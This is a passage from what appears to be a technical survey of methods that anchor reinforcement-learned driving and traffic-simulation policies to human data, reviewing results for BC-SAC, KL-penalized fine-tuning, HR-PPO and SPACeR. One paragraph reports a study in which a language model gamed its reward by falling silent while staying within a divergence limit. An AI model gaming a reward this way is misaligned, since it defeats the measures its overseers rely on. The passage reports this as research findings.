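| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |
| Entered another lane wrongly or merged badly, and collided | 7 | 0 |
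| Was hit by a car after departing from the recording | 15 | 6 |

The last row is partly an effect of log replay and overstates the danger, because replayed cars cannot brake for a car that drives more slowly than the recorded human did. With reactive drivers, the test would miss the discourtesy, because it would record no failure when someone had to brake for a car that was slow for no visible reason.

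BC-SAC made seven bad merges and MGAIL made none, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Lu and colleagues point out that they never rewarded BC-SAC for following traffic rules, so it learned them only by imitation. Training it to maximize reward may have weakened what it learned that way. BC-SAC clearly drove more like a person than RL alone did, but the evidence that it matched the imitation methods is weak.

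### Fine-tuning a model that already imitates people

BC-SAC learns from recordings and reward at the same time. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes a two-stage approach in which developers first train a competent driving model, usually by imitation, and then refine it with RL. Companies also train language models this way, and many of the driving models resemble them in how they work: at each step, they assign probabilities to a fixed list of short movements, pick one, and continue from there.

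Researchers built most of the models below to simulate traffic, so a single model moves every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. This makes practice easy to run, but the collision rates below also come from traffic made up of the model's own copies. Part of any improvement could therefore come from conventions that only the copies share, although imitation makes this less likely than in pure self-play.

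In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) moved from BC-SAC to fine-tuning. Their reward starts from two quantities, the distance between each simulated road user and its recorded position and a penalty for collisions, and subtracts both. The distance term keeps the model close to human behavior. They scored the result with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, whose realism score gives collisions and leaving the road half the weight together, and speed 5% (a later section explains the score). For their larger model, the realism score rose from 0.549 to 0.608, and its collision component rose from 0.673 to 0.877. All four scores for how naturally the road users moved fell slightly.

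Most of the gain came from practice at staying near the recording rather than from the collision penalty. Fine-tuning Peng and colleagues' smaller model with the penalty set to zero raised its collision score from 0.544 to 0.834. A penalty of 2 raised the score slightly further, to 0.863. With a penalty of 10, the score fell back to 0.831 and the model strayed further from the recordings. They suspect that collisions are too rare and noisy a signal to learn from when they dominate the reward.

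*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) points out a basic flaw in rewarding a car for staying near the recording. If another car behaves differently in the simulation than it did on the road, the most human response may be to depart from the recording too. Rushing back to the recorded position could be unnatural.

Dropping the human data after the first stage is not a good alternative. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) continued training a cloned driver with RL and no penalty for departing from human behavior. The distance it drove per collision or departure from the road rose from 0.25 to 3.47 kilometres. But the gap between its distribution of sideways jerk (how abruptly sideways acceleration changes) and that of human drivers grew from 0.9 to 3.3 m/s³. This was about the same as for a driver they had trained by RL from scratch, so by this measure the benefit of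 starting from human driving was lost. Forward jerk did become more human, probably because they had designed the reward to produce smooth driving at normal speeds. Cornelisse and colleagues saw similar drift in cars trained only on reward, and the next section covers how they used a small amount of human data to prevent it.

### How a penalty for departing from the pretrained model works

The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalize the policy for choosing differently. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the copy's. For a single decision, the policy that earns the most after this penalty has a simple form:

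P(plan) = P₀(plan) · exp(R(plan)/β) / Z

P₀ is the probability under the pretrained model, R is the plan's average reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take the three merges again. Suppose the pretrained model cuts in 20% of the time, leaves a wider gap 50% of the time and merges behind 30% of the time. Cutting in causes a crash in one case in ten, the other two merges never do, and a crash costs 1. After fine-tuning, the percentages are:

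| Weight β | Cut in | Wider gap | Merge behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 18.4 | 51.0 | 30.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 57.2 | 34.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

The ratio between the two safe merges stays at 5 to 3 throughout because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. A reward based on crashes can therefore leave human customs intact. But the penalty preserves rude behavior in the recordings as well as courteous behavior. If the other driver always brakes in time, cutting in never causes a crash, so it remains at 20% for every β.

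The imitation term in BC-SAC covers only recorded situations, whereas a builder can query the frozen model in any situation the car gets into. But the model's predictions are unreliable in situations unlike the recorded ones, so a strong penalty may keep the car close to a bad action.

The penalty's effect also depends on which model the policy is compared with. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) trains an imitation branch and an RL branch in parallel and penalizes the RL branch for departing from its own previous version. This keeps each update small, but many small updates can still lead far from human driving. In that design, human-like behavior has to come from the imitation branch and from the recorded trajectories around which the RL branch tries alternatives.

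### Rewarding only the absence of collisions

*Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (Seong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes SMART, the cloned traffic model that also appears in BehaviorBench. The reward is −1 for any road user that collides during the eight-second simulation and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 keeps the model close to its pretrained version.

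For each scene, the model produces eight different futures, and training compares them with each other. If a car crashes in two of the eight, its average reward is −0.25. The two crashes then count as 0.75 worse than average and the six safe futures as 0.25 better, so the movements in the safe ones become more likely. If all eight are safe, they all count as average, so the reward doesn't change how courteously the model drives.

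Fine-tuning used only a tenth of the original training data. In 3,000 test scenes, it reduced the collision rate by 44%, from 4.13% to 2.30%, while the realism score fell from 0.7694 to 0.7673. In the riskiest tenth of scenes, it reduced the collision rate by 31%, from 24.9% to 17.1%, while realism fell by 1.3%.

The 0.0021 loss of human-likeness, which Seong and colleagues call marginal, is small in percentage terms, but good models differ very little on this score. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) compares eight models from the 2025 challenge, which all score between 0.7814 and 0.7858, so the loss is about half that range. Fewer collisions should have raised the score, so the loss on its other parts was probably larger than 0.0021. The part that covers speed, acceleration and turning fell by 1.2% overall and by 3.3%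 in the riskiest scenes.

Fine-tuning can teach the model responses that are rare in the recorded driving. In one scene, a labeling error had left a car facing the wrong way, and a fine-tuned car slowed down, backed up briefly and moved aside. The response was sensible, but a human driver following closely might not expect a car to reverse.

### Rewarding realism itself

Ahmadi and colleagues also started from SMART, but used the realism score as the reward. The challenge computes one score for a whole set of 32 simulated futures, which doesn't show which futures were good. To find out, they recomputed the score with each future left out in turn. Suppose there are four futures, and the score is 0.78 without the first, the second or the third, but 0.74 without the fourth. The average of these scores is 0.77. The fourth future gets a reward of 0.77 − 0.74 = +0.03, because the set is worse without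 it, and the others get −0.01 each.

A KL penalty again keeps the policy near the pretrained model, but its weight changes automatically during training to hold the divergence near 0.01. If that figure is per decision, it is about the divergence between braking 50% of the time and braking 57% of the time.

Ahmadi and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones, using about 8,800 scenes:

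| Reward for fine-tuning | Realism score | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% |
| Realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% |
| Collisions, leaving the road and distance from the recording | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% |
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% |

The realism reward cut collisions by 20%, almost exactly as much as the safety reward, and also improved realism. On the full validation set of 44,097 scenes, the safety reward made realism slightly but significantly worse than before fine-tuning. These results give builders with a good pretrained model a strong reason to include human-likeness in the reward rather than rely on the KL penalty alone.

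The result is less surprising given that half of the score's weight is on collisions and leaving the road, so a reward for realism is largely a reward for safety. Training on the score also makes it a weaker test, because the model may learn whatever raises it, including behavior that has little to do with human driving. Ahmadi and colleagues call the score a proxy and warn that it may have flaws.

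Their examples do include courtesy. In one, the pretrained model drives a car into a pedestrian at the entrance to a traffic circle, and the fine-tuned model avoids the collision. In another, the pretrained model pulls a parked car out in front of a passing car and causes a crash, and the fine-tuned model waits for the road to clear. They do not report how often the model yields, and every failure they illustrate is a collision or a departure from the road, so a car that pulled out and only made someone brake would not have stood out.

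### Correcting a human-like path with an optimizer

A builder can also combine imitation with explicit safety requirements without any RL. Gariboldi, Corno and Jin (2024), in *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving*, describe a planner that works in three steps:

1. A rule-based component simulates 15 candidate paths, using five target speeds and three positions in the lane, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.
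2. A small neural network takes this path and the car's last two seconds of motion, and predicts where a human would drive over the next eight seconds. It learned this from more than 88,000 recorded scenes.
3. An optimizer adjusts the predicted path to stay on the road and clear of obstacles.

The optimizer minimizes a weighted sum of the squares of five quantities: the sideways distance from the human-like path, the difference in heading, the steering angle, and the steering angle's rate of change and acceleration. Large weights on the first two keep the car close to what the network predicted, so they serve the same purpose as the imitation weight. A separate calculation sets the speed so that the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

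This design is much easier to inspect than a fine-tuned network. An engineer can plot the paths before and after optimization, see where they differ, and change a safety margin without retraining the network. Gariboldi and colleagues found that the network's path often left the lane in difficult cases and that the corrected path stayed inside it.

However, avoiding collisions is only a soft constraint. If the optimizer cannot find a collision-free path, the car reuses the previous one, which may no longer be safe. The optimizer also treats other people only as obstacles or as vehicles to follow. It will keep a polite gap if the network predicts one, but when it has to change the path, it does not favor the change that bothers others least.

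The evidence is thin. Gariboldi and colleagues give benchmark scores for five earlier planners but none for their own. They judge human-likeness mainly by eye, noting that the car swings wide in curves as people do and accelerates more gently than a standard optimizer. They also cite lower peak jerk during one car-following maneuver, but smoother driving is not always more human, since Da Col and colleagues' cloned drivers were smoother than the people they had learned from. The planner did drive a six-seat shuttle in real traffic, where it was most stable below 15 km/h. That may be enough to make it attractive for a slow vehicle on a known route.

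### Setting the imitation weight

Like a courtesy weight, an imitation weight does not carry over from one system to another. Seong and colleagues used β = 0.1 and Pei and colleagues used 0.04, but their rewards are on different scales. The training schedule also matters in BC-SAC, where Lu and colleagues made one imitation update for every eight RL updates. It is easier to choose how far the policy may depart from the pretrained model and let the weight adjust, as Ahmadi and colleagues did. A builder who prefers a fixed weight can start with values a factor of ten apart.

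Pei and colleagues tried three, also with the realism score as the reward. It came to 0.7732 with β = 0.004, 0.7740 with 0.04 and 0.7724 with 0.4. They explain that the lowest weight let the model forget human behavior and the highest kept it from learning to avoid collisions. The explanation fits what Lu and Seong and their colleagues found, but the numbers barely support it. This test used 2% of the validation scenes, or about 880. Judging by the standard errors that Ahmadi and colleagues report for the full set, a score from so few scenes is uncertain by about 0.002, although comparing models on the same scenes removes some of that. A builder should use many more scenes and look at several measures:

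| Measure | Weight probably too low | Weight probably too high |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the pretrained model | Still rising late in training | Hardly moves from zero |
| Collisions in difficult scenes | Lower, or erratic between training runs | About as frequent as before fine-tuning |
| Speed compared with recorded drivers | Clearly slower or faster, or many cars standing still | About the same |
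| Jerk and steering compared with recorded drivers | More extreme values | About the same |
| Hit by replayed cars | More often than before | About as often as before |

It helps to check separately whether cars are standing still. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a traffic model scored very well on a speed-related reward because most of its cars had stopped. The remedy was to report, alongside the reward, the share of cars that move less than 10 centimetres per step and the average speed as a fraction of the recorded speed.

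A low weight also magnifies the effect of simulator errors. Suppose that in the merge example, the wider gap seems to cause a crash in 1% of cases only because a replayed car fails to brake. With β = 0.1, the wider gap's share falls from 57% to 55%. With β = 0.01, it falls from 62.5% to 38%, so the simulator error substantially changes how courteously the car merges.

Some problems that seem to call for a different imitation weight have a better fix. If the car is safe but slow, a small reward for progress is worth trying before a higher imitation weight. If it crashes only in rare situations, more training on those situations may help without making it drive less like a human elsewhere. Where practice takes a lot of computing because the simulator has to render camera images, the builder can train a separate driver by RL in a simple simulator and have the pretrained model learn from what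 that driver would do in the same situations. Da Col and colleagues needed about 6,800 practice runs with this method to reach a level that took direct RL 6.2 million, and the resulting model's jerk was closer to that of human drivers. But the model also picks up the RL-trained driver's style. Two of the other RL-trained drivers they used as teachers did better on the main score but drove far more jerkily, and so did the models that learned from them.

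## Anchoring a reward-trained driver to a small amount of human data

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned from a lot of human driving. A builder with only an hour of recordings can instead train the car mostly by self-play and use the recordings only to penalize it for driving in ways that people don't. With 30 minutes of human driving, Cornelisse and colleagues cut a self-play car's at-fault collision rate among replayed human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%.

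The idea comes from games. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used it in chess, Go and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete but also have to cooperate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added it to self-play, and two versions of the resulting program outscored every regular participant in a 200-game tournament with 62 people.

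### Clone, freeze, practice

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the recordings by behavior cloning, then freeze it. This is the anchor.
2. Create a second policy, the learner, with random weights, and let it control the road users in the simulator.
3. Train the learner on the task reward minus a KL penalty with weight β, as in fine-tuning, for departing from the anchor in the situations that the learner gets into.

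During training, the anchor only supplies probabilities for comparison and doesn't drive. As in fine-tuning, it settles the choice between actions that earn the same reward. When one action earns slightly more because it saves time, the choice depends on the anchor's weight.

The penalty has to apply throughout training. Bakhtin and colleagues found that self-play without a continuing penalty still departed from human conventions, even when it started from a cloned policy.

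### Two directions of the KL divergence

The KL divergence between two policies depends on which one comes first. If the learner picks action a with probability π(a) and the anchor picks it with probability τ(a), the two versions are

Learner to anchor: KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/τ(a))

Anchor to learner: KL(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) · ln(τ(a)/π(a))

where each sum runs over all actions. Suppose a car can either yield or go. The anchor yields 90% of the time and the learner 50%. The learner-to-anchor divergence is then 0.51, and the anchor-to-learner divergence is 0.37.

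*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that the two versions measure disagreement over different actions. The learner-to-anchor version measures it only over actions the learner takes, so it mainly penalizes the car for doing what people don't do. The anchor-to-learner version uses the anchor's actions instead, and mainly penalizes the car for failing to do what people do.

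The two divergences differ most when one policy never takes an action that the other sometimes takes. If the anchor never goes and the learner occasionally does, the learner-to-anchor divergence is infinite, but the anchor-to-learner divergence is small. If the learner always goes and the anchor yields 90% of the time, the anchor-to-learner divergence is infinite, but the learner-to-anchor divergence is only 2.3.

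### How much rudeness each direction allows

Suppose going is worth 0.157 more than yielding, the same advantage that discounting gave the 38-step trip over the 64-step trip earlier. The anchor goes with probability 0.1, and the learner goes with probability p.

With the learner-to-anchor penalty, the best p maximizes

0.157p − β · [p · ln(p/0.1) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/0.9)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

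p/(1 − p) = (0.1/0.9) · exp(0.157/β)

The anchor's odds of going are 1 to 9, and the reward multiplies them by exp(0.157/β). For β = 0.1, the factor is 4.8, so the odds become 0.53 and p is 0.35. This is the two-action case of the exponential formula for fine-tuning in the previous section.

With the anchor-to-learner penalty, the parts that depend on p are

0.157p + β · [0.1 · ln(p) + 0.9 · ln(1 − p)]

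The expression in brackets is a behavior cloning objective with the anchor as the demonstrator. It resembles the imitation term in BC-SAC, except that it applies in situations the learner visits instead of recorded ones. Setting the derivative to zero now gives a quadratic equation:

0.157p² − (0.157 − β)p − 0.1β = 0

For β = 0.1, its solution between 0 and 1 is 0.49. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a paper on training language models, derives the solutions for any number of actions. The table shows how often the best policy goes at several weights.

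| Weight β | Learner-to-anchor penalty | Anchor-to-learner penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 72% | 73% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 94% |

When the penalty is strong, its direction hardly matters. At a strength of 0.1, the anchor-to-learner penalty allows clearly more rudeness than the reverse direction. At 0.01, it preserves a little courtesy because it grows without limit as the learner's probability of yielding approaches zero.

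The gap is much wider for rudeness that is rare among people. Suppose β is 0.1 and the anchor goes in only 1 of 1,000 cases. Under the learner-to-anchor penalty, the reward multiplies the odds of going by 4.8, so the car goes in about 0.5% of cases. The anchor-to-learner penalty lets it go in 36% of cases. That rate would be about the same if the anchor never went, because the penalty would then be −β · ln(1 − p), and the best p would be 1 − 0.1/0.157, or about 0.36.

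A builder who uses the anchor-to-learner penalty therefore needs a weight larger than the reward gained by driving rudely. In this example, a weight above 0.157 keeps the probability of a maneuver that the anchor never makes at zero. With the learner-to-anchor penalty, that probability stays at zero for any weight.

That strictness helps only if the anchor represents human driving well. A policy cloned from half an hour of driving may give almost no probability to swerving around a fallen ladder, because no ladder fell in that half hour. The learner-to-anchor penalty would then discourage the swerve as strongly as it discourages a rude merge. The anchor-to-learner penalty would discourage the swerve less, which is a reason to use it when the anchor is trained on little data.

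*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) uses the anchor-to-learner direction, as do Cornelisse and colleagues (2026). *SPACeR* and Bakhtin and colleagues use learner-to-anchor. A builder can't copy the weights in the table into any of these systems, because the example covers a single decision, whereas training applies the penalty at every step of a trip.

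### HR-PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky call their method Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO), after Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used RL algorithm. Their cloning data came from 200 nine-second scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, or 30 minutes of driving by the vehicle that made the recordings. They left out the surrounding cars because those cars' positions were recorded with more noise.

The learner's only reward was +1 for reaching its goal, but a car that crashed or left the road disappeared from the scene and could no longer earn it. The penalty weight was 0.06. Training covered 140 million steps on the same 200 scenes and took about five days.

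The researchers then tested single cars among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes:

| Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play without anchor | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| HR-PPO | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The anchor nearly halved the self-play car's collisions. HR-PPO collided about as often as the anchor but reached its goal far more often. These comparisons count all collisions, not just at-fault ones.

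On the training scenes, the anchored (HR-PPO) cars also matched the recorded drivers' speeds more closely, with an average error 64% smaller than that of unanchored cars. After watching both kinds of car in 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the drop in collisions partly to the larger distances the anchored cars kept from other vehicles.

When driving among copies of themselves, however, the anchored HR-PPO cars had no clear advantage. In the main experiment, they collided slightly less often than unanchored cars on the training scenes (3.0% against 4.0%). But when the researchers repeated training with ten different random seeds, using only 50 scenes to save computing time, the anchored cars did slightly worse on average. They reached 91.1% of their goals instead of 93.6%, collided in 5.0% of cases instead of 3.3%, and left the road in 5.1% instead of 3.5%.

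So the anchor probably lowers performance slightly among copies and raises it a lot among replayed drivers, as one would expect if it replaces private conventions with human ones. The gain among replayed drivers comes from one main training run per method, but at more than 12 percentage points it is several times the variation between runs in the ten-seed test.

### SPACeR and large anchors

*SPACeR* (October 2025) keeps the self-play but uses a much stronger anchor, a version of the traffic model SMART that was trained on about 500,000 scenes and then trained further in simulation, with a method called CAT-K, to stay near the recordings. The anchor receives the whole scene and its history, while the learner receives only what is currently within 50 metres. The learner has about 65,000 parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as the anchor.

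The large network is needed only for training. Afterwards, the small one drives alone, so it can simulate traffic much faster. The researchers compared the methods on a sample of the Waymo validation scenes, controlling only the cars:

| Method | Realism score | Distance from recording | Scenes simulated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without anchor | 0.710 | 12.7 m | 212 |
| HR-PPO, retrained | 0.716 | 12.3 m | 212 |
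| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m | 212 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 m | 22.5 |
| SMART after CAT-K, the anchor | 0.766 | 1.5 m | 22.5 |

Error is the distance from the recording, averaged over time, in whichever simulated future came closest to it. SPACeR's cars had about a third of the unanchored cars' error, but still nearly three times their anchor's. SPACeR's model ran more than nine times as fast as the imitation models.

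HR-PPO's weak result here is little evidence of what a small anchor can do. SPACeR cloned HR-PPO's anchor from the full dataset but had to keep the penalty weight at 0.01 because larger values made training unstable. With the SMART-type anchor, it could raise the weight to 1. SPACeR tried HR-PPO with both directions of the divergence and reported the better version, and its main conclusions stayed the same. However, the direction may have had little effect at a weight as low as 0.01.

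*SPACeR* also adds a human-likeness reward, the logarithm of the probability that the anchor gives to the learner's chosen action. The learner-to-anchor KL divergence already includes this quantity and a term that rewards the learner for varying its actions. Without the variety term, the reward favors the single action with the highest probability under the anchor. In the tests, adding only the human-likeness reward to the goal reward left the realism score at 0.69 and the distance at 21 metres, while adding only the KL penalty gave 0.73 and 4.1 metres.

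In one of these tests, the researchers removed the reward for arriving but kept the KL penalty and the penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Realism rose slightly, to 0.74, and the distance from the recordings also rose, to 4.7 metres. As with BC-SAC, discounting gives the car no reason to hurry when arriving earns nothing, and a car anchored to human driving still keeps moving. This suits simulated traffic, but a taxi has to reach a particular address, so its builder would need to supply the destination another way, such as by giving it a route to follow.

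SPACeR reached 0.73 for realism even when anchored to a reference model that had only 300,000 parameters and scored 0.64.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

In the SPACeR experiments, the anchor was trained on the whole dataset, so the results could not show how much human data an anchor needs. In most of the experiments, pedestrians and cyclists also followed their recorded paths during self-play, which gave the learner a second source of human behavior. Cornelisse and colleagues removed this source by letting the learner control everyone, then varied the amount of data used to train the anchor.

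They cloned anchors from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. Each learner then practiced for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The reward was the bare one from the merge example, and the penalty weight was 0.075.

The table gives results for one tested car among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes. The last row shows SMART fine-tuned with CAT-K, a model that learned by imitation from the full Waymo training set.

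| Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-play only) | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 52 days (SMART) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human data gave nearly all of the reduction in at-fault collisions. The differences between 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours are within the margins of error of about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. When driving among copies of themselves, cars with these three anchors also collided in at most 0.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for unanchored cars. This is a better result than HR-PPO's, possibly because training used 250 times as many scenes and more than 140 times as many steps.

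With the anchor, however, the share of cars that left the road roughly doubled, from 0.6% to between 1.1% and 1.4%. If no run had both kinds of failure, the combined rate of at-fault collisions and road departures fell from 2.7% without an anchor to 2.1% with 30 minutes of data and 1.8% with 3 hours. This drop is much smaller than the drop in collisions alone. Whether the anchor is worth using depends on what is beside the road.

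Ten minutes of human data was too little. At-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose because the tested car was in a collision that was not its fault in 2.5% of runs, up from 0.6%. Like BC-SAC, the weakly anchored car may have driven more slowly than the recorded driver, causing replayed cars to hit it.

The test also favors cars trained in replayed traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars directly among replayed drivers, the at-fault rate in this test was 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than with any anchor. The same cars did worse among copies of themselves, at 0.8% to 1.2%, so a log-replay score alone is not enough to choose a training method.

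#### Speed, position and crash severity

The anchored cars' trips were longer, 64 steps instead of 38, and also matched the recorded trips better. The average error fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the direction of travel and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. The anchored cars still hurried compared with the human drivers, who had up to 90 steps to reach the same destination, because each destination is the driver's last position in a nine-second recording.

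Cornelisse and colleagues also estimated how severe the at-fault collisions were from the change in the tested car's velocity at impact, which predicts injuries well. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. The share of collisions with a change above 15 mph (6.7 m/s), where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

These severity figures are inconsistent and need some caution. For the unanchored cars, 23.3% of collisions were above 6.7 m/s and another 38.3% were above 2.2 m/s, so the average must be at least 2.4 m/s, but the paper gives 2.1 m/s (and 1.8 m/s for the anchored cars). The percentages and averages may cover different sets of collisions. The anchored cars had only 62 at-fault collisions, so their 2.0% can hardly be more than one crash. The true share could be several times higher, though still well below 23%.

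The evidence on courtesy comes from watching videos. Cornelisse and colleagues describe anchored cars that follow at a greater distance, avoid cutting in and yield at intersections. They do not count how often anchored and unanchored cars do this, or measure how hard each kind makes others brake. Any courtesy the cars learned from the human examples came from expert drivers at the wheel of Waymo vehicles, who may drive more carefully than most people.

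#### What the 30 minutes leave out

The 30 minutes cover only the human actions the anchor learned to copy. The learner practiced in up to 50,000 recorded scenes (125 hours of recordings), which supplied the road layout, everyone's starting position and speed, and a destination for each road user. The destinations also carry some information about human driving, because each one is where a real driver ended up a few seconds later.

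With the 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14% when the learner practiced in 10 different scenes to 0.7% when it practiced in 50,000. A builder who wants to move the method to a new city needs little human driving data from that city, but still needs many maps and plausible starting positions.

### The hardest scenes

Most Waymo scenes require little coordination, so Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 scenes, out of 10,000, in which other road users' paths crossed the recording vehicle's path most often. They ran each policy ten times in every selected scene. The table shows at-fault collision rates for policies trained in 50,000 scenes.

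| Human data | Replayed drivers | Intelligent Driver Model |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-play only) | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 52 days (SMART) | 2.7% | Not tested |

Anchors made from at least 30 minutes of driving lowered the collision rate among replayed drivers to 2.1–2.8%, which is three to four times the rate in ordinary scenes. Some of these collisions may be unavoidable, because a replayed car can cut in too abruptly for any reaction to help.

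In these scenes, the anchored cars finished the trip without any collision or leaving the road in 92% to 95% of runs, compared with 43% for SMART. SMART's at-fault collision rate of 2.7% lies within the anchored cars' range, so for at-fault collisions the results do not support the paper's claim that the anchored cars keep their lead by the same margins.

The anchor also helped less among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, where the 3-hour anchor lowered the at-fault rate only from 3.8% to 3.6%. Human conventions are probably less useful among cars that follow a formula. Part of the gain among replayed drivers may also come from matching their timing, which would be unnecessary around drivers who can react.

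Cornelisse and colleagues think the learners get too little practice with difficult encounters, because self-play scenes built from nine-second recordings contain few of them. They suggest practicing more often in scenes where the learner does badly, hiding some road users from the simulated drivers (as Gigaflow did), and letting the anchor drive some of the other cars. The last idea would take little extra work to try because the anchor already exists. The learner could then practice with cars that drive roughly like people and react to it, although those cars would also crash a lot.

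### Why the learner can drive better than its anchor

The 30-minute anchor drives poorly on its own. In replayed traffic, it finished only 37% of its trips without colliding or leaving the road, and among copies of itself it finished 28%. The learner trained with it finished 97% of its trips among copies of itself.

Part of the explanation is that small errors compound, as described earlier. 87% of the anchor's moment-to-moment predictions were close to the human's movement in recorded situations it had not trained on. The learner starts from random driving and practices for billions of steps, so it constantly gets into situations that the recordings don't cover and learns from the reward how to get out of them.

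The reward can also outweigh the penalty in dangerous situations. Suppose the car is drifting toward the edge of the road, and the anchor gives steering back a probability of only 5% because no recorded driver was in that position. With a learner-to-anchor penalty and β = 0.1, the penalty for always steering back is 0.1 · ln(20), or about 0.3. Leaving the road lowers the reward by 1, so the learner does better by steering back. In ordinary driving, the anchor determines how the car drives, as imitation does in BC-SAC.

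An anchor-to-learner penalty corrects the mistake less completely. If steering back is worth 1 more than drifting on, the best policy with β = 0.1 still drifts on in about 9% of such decisions. The car can usually correct itself a moment later, but the remaining drift may be one reason anchored cars leave the road more often. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that their cars left the road more often as they raised the penalty's weight, and concluded that the cars were still copying some of the anchor's bad actions.

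Nobody has shown that these explanations are sufficient. Cornelisse and colleagues do not know how much the result depends on the anchor's own driving or on whether the anchor spreads its probability over many actions or puts it all on one. They also do not know exactly how the learner corrects the anchor's mistakes. The results with SPACeR's small reference model suggest that the anchor's quality matters little above some level, while the 10-minute anchor shows there is a lower limit. An obvious experiment would keep the recordings fixed and vary only the anchor's network or confidence.

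The written reward in driving leaves out most of what people care about, whereas the score in Diplomacy measures exactly who did well. The anchor is supposed to stand in for the missing terms, but Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that there is no theory yet of when a KL penalty can do that.

### A cloned anchor is not a person

A learner can stay close to its anchor and still do things that no person would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple proof. Suppose people never take some action, but the clone used as the anchor can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. A learner that copies the clone exactly will take the action 1% of the time. The KL divergence from learner to clone is then zero, but the divergence from learner to people is infinite.

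The problem is worst in new situations, where a careful imitator has to treat many actions as possible. Reward training then favors the ones that earn high reward. Half an hour of driving covers far fewer road conditions than the enormous datasets of self-driving car developers, who, as Cohen and colleagues note, keep running into conditions their data doesn't cover.

They also show how a learner can stop acting like a human while its measured divergence from human behavior stays small. They trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and limited its total divergence from the original model. The trained model learned to say nothing. The first few silences used up most of the permitted divergence, but after those the original model predicted more silence, so each further one added almost no divergence.

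A car might do something similar with speed. An anchor that takes the car's current speed as an input, as the one in the 2026 study does, may predict that a fast car will stay fast. The learner would then be penalized for accelerating but not for continuing to drive fast. No one has tested this in driving, but plotting the divergence over a whole trip alongside the car's speed and the recorded driver's speed would be an easy check.

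Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action no more than the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible model of the demonstrator, and asks for help when the total across actions is too low. They have no practical way to build it yet, though they suggest that several models together might approximate it. For a half-hour anchor, the builder can make a rough version by cloning several anchors from different parts of the recordings and comparing their outputs. If the anchors differ on who should go first at a particular kind of intersection, the builder needs more recordings of that intersection, because a larger penalty would only hold the car closer to an anchor's guess.

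## Combining imitation and reward for robots that move among pedestrians

Builders of pavement robots have fewer written rules to turn into rewards than builders of self-driving cars. Drivers can usually tell who goes first from a line, a sign or a rule, but two people who meet in a corridor have none of these. Customs also vary by place, such as whether people keep left or right. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) describes a way to adapt one trained robot to either custom and reports a test in a simulated corridor.

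Crowd navigation also has less data to imitate. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) reports that SCAND, a dataset of people steering two robots through crowds by remote control, contains 8.7 hours of recordings. The largest driving model in the previous section learned from 52 days of data. Recordings of people walking are much easier to get, but they show how people treat each other, not how they treat robots. Someone who would brush past a stranger may give a four-legged robot a wide berth, or stand in its way to see what it does.

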